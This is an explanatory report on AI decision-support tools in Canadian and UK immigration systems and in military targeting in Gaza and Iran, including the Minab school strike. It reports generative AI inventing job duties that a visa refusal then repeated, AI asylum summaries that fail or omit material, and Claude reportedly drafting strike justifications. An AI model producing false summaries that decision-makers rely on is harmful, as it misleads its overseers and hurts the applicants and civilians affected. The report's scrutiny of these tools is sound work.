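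Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that a high-risk flag makes officers prone to automation bias and more likely to look for reasons to refuse. The evidence is thin, as she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. That is very little time to notice what a spreadsheet leaves out, though officers may spend longer on difficult files if the average includes those the model has already cleared.

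IRCC launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool in 2023. It learns patterns from cases in which officers confirmed that applicants had tried to misuse the system, for example with forged documents. The department uses those patterns to choose new applications for further verification. It sensibly puts a separate human step between the tool's outputs and the officers who decide applications, but the software still helps determine which applicants come under suspicion.

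### A refusal based on a false summary

IRCC's rule covers refusals and recommendations to refuse, but not the facts an officer reads before refusing. In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University, saying her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done and had not mentioned in her application. The letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI in the review and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content. IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) recounts the case from the Toronto Star's reporting.

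The false duties could have led an officer to refuse the application even if the software never recommended refusing it. A reviewer with the file open could have caught the error in seconds, so either nobody checked the summary against the application or the check was very poor.

The department's statements about generative AI are hard to reconcile. The briefing note from that same month bars generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but lists creating summaries as one of the department's uses of it. Taous Ait, a spokeswoman for the minister, told The Canadian Press that AI tools generate summaries for officers but play "no role in decision-making", Global News reported. IRCC's website, however, describes tools that make "some decisions" on routine cases, so Ait's denial is true only if approving someone's eligibility does not count as a decision.

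### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for Canada's federal government, applies to any system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes tools that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Unlike the US Department of Homeland Security, a Canadian department therefore cannot exempt a system by pointing to human review.

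Before it launches a system, the department must complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision's effects on people. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers earn points, and the percentage score places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level II impacts are moderate and likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III impacts are high and can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV impacts are very high and often permanent. The department must publish the results and update them when the system's functions or scope change.

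The level then determines the safeguards. Before the amendments of June 2025, the main ones were as follows.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required | None required | Human intervention during the process; a human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Same as Level III |
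| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments can also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level I, a department need only publish a general explanation of common results, but at the higher levels it must give each person it refuses a meaningful explanation. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments aimed to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions to the questionnaire.

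IRCC reads the Directive's scope more narrowly than the guide seems to allow. It states on its website that a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client, and it lists the software that sorts study permit applications as exempt. Yet judging how complex an application is looks very much like a "related assessment". The department lists an assessment of its spreadsheet tool, evidently Chinook, as in progress.

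### The visitor visa model's assessment

IRCC published its assessment of the visitor visa model in January 2022 and rated it Level II. Das and colleagues counted 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. Only nine of the risk questions asked for a long written answer. IRCC described bias tests, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, but repeatedly noted that much of this material was not public. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model only sorts files and makes positive decisions.

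That reasoning covers the people the model approves but not those it leaves for officers. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with Reddit posts by applicants, some of whom needed visas for a job offer or so that parents could help with a new baby. These posts are not a representative sample, but they show why a delay that IRCC considers reversible may not be, since a visa that arrives after the birth cannot make up for the missed visit.

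The Directive allows a Level II system to decide without human involvement, so it does not require visitor visa refusals to be made by an officer. Canada's immigration statute also permits automated systems to make decisions. IRCC's promise that only officers will refuse applications is therefore the department's own policy. If IRCC let the model refuse applications, it would have to update the assessment. The new score might reach Level III, where a human must make the final decision, but the Directive does not guarantee that it would.

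The peer review is also weaker than it appears. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, wrote it in 2018, a year before the Directive took effect and more than three years before IRCC extended the models worldwide. IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything the Directive asks about. The reviewers praised the decision tree as transparent and suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain, which was probably the right choice for a system that affects people's rights. But the reviewers mainly examined the modelling, not what officers do with the files the model sends them.

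### Why the court's caseload has grown

An applicant can ask the Federal Court for *judicial review* of a refusal, a check on whether the decision was lawful and properly reasoned. The court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020, in line with the previous decade, and 9,700 in 2021. It received more than 28,000 in 2025 and more than 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global News. By the end of June the 2026 figure had passed 14,000, and Chief Justice Alan Diner expected at least 33,000 for the year, according to CityNews' *Weekend and vacation work needed at Federal Court due to high caseload* (2026). The court has 44 judges, no more than in 2020.

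Immigration lawyers blame automation for part of the increase. Jacqueline Bonisteel told The Canadian Press that officers now spend less time on each file and that "canned lines" appear in almost every refusal. Another lawyer, Nalini Reddy, described a client whom IRCC refused because her family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. The woman's partner was Canadian, but her children and the rest of her family were in the Philippines. Reddy says such mistakes used to be unusual but are now common.

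IRCC denies that technology is driving the increase. Ait pointed to record numbers of decisions and to more applications than Canada's immigration targets have room for. Bonisteel agrees that higher demand and tighter targets could explain part of the increase. The previous chief justice, Paul Crampton, also linked the surge to rising applications and refusals. A law passed in March 2026 that restricts late refugee claims has since led to more than 2,000 constitutional challenges, but it cannot explain the growth before then.

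The timing does not show what caused the rise in court cases. Chinook and the first sorting models were in use by 2018, well before the court caseload jumped, and the jump began before IRCC extended the models worldwide. Annual refusal figures would help. If refusals rose more than fourfold between 2020 and 2025, as the caseload did, higher volume could explain nearly all of the increase. If refusals only doubled, refused applicants became more than twice as likely to sue, and worse reasons for refusal would be a more plausible cause. Even then, the effect of Chinook would be hard to separate from that of pressure on officers to work faster, because a manager who wants more decisions per day has good reason to use both.

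### What the court has said about Chinook

In the leading case, *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit by IRCC argued that AI had helped make the decision through Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made it. According to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), he also held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. The court asks whether the reasons are justified, transparent and intelligible, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Vavilov* (2019).

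Later applicants also failed when they challenged the tool itself, but some succeeded by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. In *Luk* (2024), the court held that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a study permit consisted largely of standard wording that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond accepted that standard wording can be proper but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), he set aside another refusal because the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. He did not find that Chinook had caused the error, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool shows an officer only part of the application.

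This approach means the court does not have to work out what the software did. It also makes the software itself very difficult to challenge, because the applicant needs evidence that IRCC may not have kept. CILA notes that in *Ocran* (2022) the court heard a complaint that IRCC did not retain Chinook spreadsheets, but left the issue for another case. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court set aside a study permit refusal because the officer had not addressed detailed evidence about the applicant's career plans. The court decided it did not need the deleted Chinook material to see this, but Justice Battista cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where risk indicators are present.

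*Mehrara* is the most recent Chinook ruling in Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey. The court still overturns refusals on the ordinary ground that an officer ignored evidence. *Canada Visa Refusal Overturned After Officer Ignored Key Evidence* (Singh, 2026) reports a new example involving a visitor visa. But the lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the model sorted their file, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether the model sorted it.

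Winning in court does not guarantee a better decision, because the judge normally sends the application back to IRCC. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario lawyer, won a case for an Afghan refugee after an officer failed to look at all the evidence. He says the second decision copied the reasons from the first and repeated its mistake. His client went back to the Federal Court and, more than a year and a half later, still had no hearing date.

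## United Kingdom: software that recommends enforcement and summarises asylum claims

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used to sort visa applications with software, as Canada still does. Its "streaming" algorithm rated each application red, amber or green for risk, based on nationality and other factors, according to a blog on the Electronic Immigration Network. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the algorithm in court. The government refused to explain how it worked, the Electronic Immigration Network reported at the time. The Home Office withdrew the algorithm in 2020, before any judge had ruled on whether such ratings were legal.

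The department now uses software to help enforcement staff choose their next case and to help asylum caseworkers get through long documents. It says officials make the decisions in both areas.

### What IPIC recommends

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a tool for staff who enforce immigration law against people already in the UK. The Home Office explained how it works to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a "business rule" includes or excludes cases that meet certain conditions and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. A hypothetical rule might select people who lost an appeal more than three months ago and hold a valid passport, and recommend that an official consider removing them from the country. The software ranks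 the results, and managers can narrow them to suit their priorities.

An official then accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not. Accepting it does not by itself start the action, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system.

Privacy International, a group that campaigns against surveillance, spent a year trying to get documents about the IPIC tool. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that IPIC processes data on people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, as well as data from GPS ankle tags. The training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay if they lived in the UK before Brexit.

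The Home Office told the ICO that it does not use IPIC for decisions to grant bail, set bail conditions or order removals. It said the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next. The ICO read the withheld material and agreed. This could be true even if the software puts someone at the top of a list for possible removal, since it can do that without recommending how an official should decide the case. But the Home Office's *IPIC Business Rules Support Service Order Form*, a contract with the software company BJSS, describes the product as a way to "recommend and prioritise interventions", which goes beyond choosing the order of cases. For someone the department has left alone for years, the decision to open their file may also matter most.

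### Why rejecting takes more work than accepting

Privacy International found that officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an official receives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and that accepting one takes two minutes and rejecting one takes six. Accepting them all takes 200 minutes. Rejecting the 20 wrong ones raises the total to 280, and a manager who counts only completed cases will see only that the official is slow. The difference probably matters most in doubtful cases, where an official who vaguely senses that something is wrong can either click "accept" or work out an argument that will satisfy a manager.

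Asking officials to explain rejections is reasonable, because the people who maintain the rules need to know which ones produce bad recommendations. A short reason for every choice would give them that information and also help auditors. At present, someone auditing the 100 cases could read why the official rejected 20 recommendations but would have no evidence that anyone had thought about the other 80. The shorter period for undoing an acceptance makes this worse, since a wrongful acceptance is the mistake that can hurt someone. Entering the action separately in the casework system gives the official another chance to notice a mistake, provided they think again and don't just copy the recommendation across.

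The Home Office replied through the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. It also said that IPIC makes no automated decisions, does not learn from data and does no profiling, and that a person reviews every recommendation before any decision affecting a migrant. These points are all compatible with the unequal paperwork. The ICO accepted the reply in November 2024, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and did not test whether the human review worked.

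Acceptance rates would be a first step in measuring how much IPIC's recommendations influence officials. Hausman could show how ICE officers responded to their detention tool because the records included both the tool's recommendations and the officers' decisions. If IPIC officials accept 60% of recommendations, the influence is probably weak. A rate of 99% would be worrying, but very good rules could also produce it. To tell the difference, the department would have to include some recommendations it knew to be wrong and see how many of them officials caught. The department checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, but a sound rule can still give a bad recommendation when the record it uses is wrong.

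Privacy International cites thousands of cases in which Home Office records held the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reprimanded the department over a different system, the watchlist that officers use at the border. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes how inaccurate records led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. By March 2026 the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. If an IPIC recommendation is based on a faulty record, an official who checks it against that record will not find the error.

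Privacy International submitted a 94-page complaint to the ICO in August 2025 that also covers a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which deals with bail conditions. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that this tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time a person must wear a GPS ankle tag. At quarterly reviews, it recommends whether to keep the tag or switch to a device the person carries. The Home Office used it for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. The tool resembles the Hurricane Score, which ICE has since retired, and a harm score is hard to describe as anything but profiling. Privacy International asks the ICO to stop the Home Office from using either tool to process personal data in immigration enforcement.

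### What the asylum tools do

An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to turn it into a short document for the caseworker. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises Home Office notes on conditions in the countries people flee. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), both tools run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

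The Electronic Immigration Network quotes a legal opinion, published in March 2026 by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, as stating that both tools "create new text" for the decision-maker instead of just indexing the existing sources. Unlike a search engine, which leaves a page unchanged even when it misses it, a tool that summarises can omit the one sentence about a man's arrest and produce text that still reads as complete.

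### The government's own evaluation

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and reported the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
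| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript, so officials without the tool took about 72 minutes. With policy search, officials saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Officials logged all these times themselves, and the department chose the offices because they were available.

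Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. In a survey with 26 responses, 23% of the caseworkers who used the remaining summaries (about six people) were not fully confident in the information. Only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. Some complained that the summaries gave no references to the transcript, so they had to search the transcript to check a claim. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. Users were happier with the search tool. 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries.

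The Home Office had reviewers check the quality of a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar share passed with and without the tools. The department does not give the size of either sample, and a small one could easily miss a modest decline. The bigger problem is that specialists had already removed the worst summaries. The pilot therefore offers some evidence that the summarisation tool does not lower the quality of decisions when an expert screens every summary first, but it cannot show what happens without that screening.

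The pilot also could not fully test for bias. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups in the summarisation trial, but there were too few cases to check every other characteristic. To find out whether caseworkers relied too much on the summaries, the evaluators interviewed 11 of them. None felt that the tool had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence on themselves. The department could have learned more by giving some caseworkers a mock case with known errors in the summary. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards.

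### What happened after the pilots

The policy search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. In an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026.

The Home Office no longer checks every summary before caseworkers receive it, so they now get faulty summaries of the kind that the pilot withheld. The Open Rights Group's investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries the tool generated between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites department documents showing that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed, or 22%, compared with 9% in the pilot.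 If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. Some of the failures may be trivial, and the specialists may have marked more strictly than their colleagues did in 2024, which would explain part of the rise.

The department responds that the summary is only an aid. Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. But Alsherif and Deen point out that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the AI's output against the original.

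If caseworkers still read the whole transcript, it is unclear how the summaries save 23 minutes. Some of the saving may not come from skipped reading. A caseworker who returns to a file after several weeks can use the summary to remember what the claim is about, and several in the pilot described it as a refresher. But if caseworkers read the summary instead of part of the transcript, its errors can reach the decision, and this is most likely when they have a backlog. The Home Office could check whether they are skipping parts of the transcript by recording how long they have it open.

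Claimants could catch some of the mistakes, since they know what they said. They can correct the record of the interview but never see the summary, as Illingworth notes, and the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI on their cases. In Canada, Kémy Adé could challenge the invented job duties because the refusal letter repeated them and disclosed the use of generative AI. A British refusal letter might also reveal an invented fact. It is much less likely to reveal that the summary left something out, because the claimant will just think the caseworker gave that part of the story no weight.

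Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms, and the Home Office refuses to release the prompt that tells the model how to summarise. Ministers say the department assessed both tools for data protection and equality before the pilots. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, Norris said in April 2026 that the department intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in use, but had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments.

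The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work at the border and on asylum, may inspect the department's AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the inspector's office asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the following year's inspections. In 2025, the office had found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied". The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers decide every claim and that it has promised to publish updated evaluations.

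### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

UK law used to follow the European rule that people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025 according to the official business guide *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, reversed this default. Since February 2026 an organisation may generally let software alone make a significant decision, as long as it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

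A stricter rule still covers sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Software alone may use such data to make a significant decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract requires the decision or the law requires or authorises it. Nearly all asylum claims are about one of these subjects, so the old restriction still largely applies to them.

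All of this depends on what counts as a solely automated decision, which the Act defines as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", though anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count, which gives the government some power to settle the question in its own favour.

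The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, written before the Act, is more specific. It expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it against other information instead of routinely applying it. An asylum caseworker who has read the transcript would easily meet this standard. One who has read only the summary has the authority to disagree but very little information on which to base a disagreement. An official who routinely accepts ankle-tag recommendations without opening the files should fail the standard. As of May 2026, the ICO was still developing a code of practice on AI (ICO, 2026).

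The Act's safeguards apply only when a human was not meaningfully involved in the decision. If software refused an asylum claim by itself, the Home Office would have to tell the claimant about the decision and offer a human review. But the safeguards would not apply if a caseworker refused the same claim after reading a faulty AI summary, and that counted as meaningful involvement. The Home Office therefore has a legal as well as a political reason to insist that its tools only assist.

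Data protection law still requires fair and accurate processing however a decision is made, and public bodies must still consider how their policies affect equality. The March 2026 legal opinion concluded that the asylum tools are probably unlawful on grounds like these, and the Open Rights Group hopes that refused applicants will use the opinion in court. But the ICO's *Immigration exemption* explains that the Home Office can restrict some data protection rights where applying them would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Applicants must also find out that an AI summary exists before they can challenge it.

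## AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces, like immigration agencies, use AI in the early stages of a decision to gather data, pick out cases and rank them. But a person on a target list gets no notice or hearing, and no court can order the decision reconsidered after an air strike, so any check on the software's output has to happen before the strike. The best-documented examples are Israel's systems in Gaza and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used against Iran, though much of what is known about both comes from anonymous officials.

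### From sensor data to an approved strike

A target-recommendation system starts by combining data. Palantir, the company behind ICE's ImmigrationOS, built Maven, which merges satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals into one interface, according to Military Times. Software then searches the data for objects and people of military interest. It might classify an object in an image as a missile launcher, or use phone records to pick out a person whose contacts resemble those of known fighters.

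The system then ranks the candidates by their value to the operation and matches them with weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff with details from fuel to munitions. The result is a strike package, which sets out the forces and weapons for an attack. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the target before a crew fires. The military calls this sequence the *kill chain*. Near the end of it, planning staff turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for air units (Defense One, 2026). A person approves each target, so this is decision support with a human in the loop.

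The software's role depends on the kind of target. A moving missile launcher has to be found and recognised on the day. Staff choose a *deliberate target*, such as a barracks, in advance and identify it from a database that analysts may have compiled years earlier. Albergotti writes that the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets.

Published accuracy figures measure how well systems recognise objects. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. These results are old, and they are little help in judging how Maven handles a building already labelled in a database.

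### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

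According to Abraham, the army approved Lavender for general use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its results and found about 90% of them correct. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. Unlike the accuracy figure in the earlier visa fraud example, this rate is the share of flags that are wrong, which is what a reviewer needs to know. The rate depends heavily on who counts as a militant. The officers said Lavender sometimes picked out police, civil defence workers, or people who shared a name with a fighter. The rate also leaves out people who were near the target.

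Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, slightly less time than the reviewer in the visa example needed for 650 files. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey cite the same list and review time as evidence that such systems keep humans in control only in name.

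The Israeli military denied that its systems choose targets. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, since the same software could be described as cross-referencing sources or as rating people. The two accounts of the review are harder to reconcile, because nobody can independently examine a person's file in 20 seconds.

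Later reporting supports some of what the officers said about the rules for strikes. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if correct, they do not show Lavender's error rate, because they cover every kind of attack and include bystanders as well as people the army misidentified.

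### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three people at a US base in Jordan. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged using AI in individual strikes.

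One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom Airwars and The Independent identified in a joint investigation. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, calls him the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which the military had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Moore's statement was about the targets in general, so it does not show what the software contributed to the strike that killed him. The software might have found the site or confirmed what analysts already believed. Marijan wants armed forces to document the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers well enough for an independent reviewer to trace who was responsible.

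### Maven at the start of the Iran war

By 2026 Maven had grown from a project for analysing images into software for planning whole campaigns. It takes in more than 150 kinds of data and includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. When the war began, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the model. Published accounts of Claude's role vary widely. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, while Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

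The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Shoker and Dorsey put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, an average of over 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that AI let his staff do hours or even days of work in seconds but that people still decided what to attack and when.

By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets had mostly run out, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Targeting software can propose more sites to hit, but it does not assess whether hitting them will help win the war.

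Supporters of these tools say they also make strikes more precise. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. That count doesn't show whether the tools made strikes more precise, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in a campaign planned by hand, which would presumably have hit fewer targets in the same period. Shoker and Dorsey are right that a state claiming greater precision should have to produce the evidence, and they consider the public evidence so far poor.

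### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators counted 157, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Several early reports gave higher figures.

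The Pentagon had still not published its report on the strike in September 2026, when Bloomberg released the fullest account of what went wrong. The Los Angeles Times also ran the account, under the title *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. The details come from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. They said smaller mistakes had accumulated, the first of them made many years earlier.

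The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall dividing the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2017 the school had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. But US intelligence still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

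Bloomberg reported in June, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), that at least one analyst had noticed changes at the site. The analyst recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but none of them updated the database either.

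That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is meant to automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. Because both lists draw on MIDB, the out-of-date entry that put the school among the possible targets presumably also kept it off the no-strike list.

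The Pentagon knew that such records became outdated. In the mid-2010s, some of its targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. A similar effort for North Korea began in 2017 and covered several thousand targets. Updating the critical ones took more than a year.

### The last days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. According to The New Indian Express, talks with Iran had just collapsed, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Ten teams working around the clock for three days (both numbers are invented) would have had about 43 minutes for each target. That is enough time to compare an old satellite image with a new one if someone thinks the comparison is worth making.

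Staff entered the Minab site into Maven still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom, so a good ranking system would have put a building with that label near the top. In earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and checking them against the aims of the operation, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

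The investigators went through databases, images, communications and computer logs, and found that staff had remained highly confident throughout that the site was a Guard facility, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Many reviewers can miss the same error if they rely on the same source. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each of five reviewers would miss 20% of wrongly labelled sites. If they judge independently, all five will miss a given error only about once in 3,000 times. But if they all take the site's identity from the same database entry, the later reviewers are unlikely to catch an error that the first one missed, and the chance that it gets through stays close to 20%.

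Some people at Centcom also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain where that expectation came from. If staff believed that the software was checking the age of the data, they would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. This differs from ordinary automation bias because staff would have been relying on the absence of a warning that Maven may never have been able to give. The reverse can happen in Canada's visa system, where an officer may treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning.

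Commanders also had an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for attacks planned for the first day of a war. Centcom vetted targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

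The Pentagon once had staff whose only job was to look for civilians. It expanded this work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, and in 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from 10 people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few were left and partly because Centcom had decided not to involve them in planning.

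No rule required such a review, though it had become routine. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the site. It was probably more likely to do so than any other step, because a team mapping the area's civilians would have had a reason to look beyond the military database, and the school was easy to find.

### Whether people or software were to blame

Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* notes that, within days of the strike, much of the coverage was about whether Claude had picked the school. Officials soon told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, agreed and blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years and had missed the new walls or failed to record the school. Lawfare likewise argued that the problem was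 not whether the kill chain included AI.

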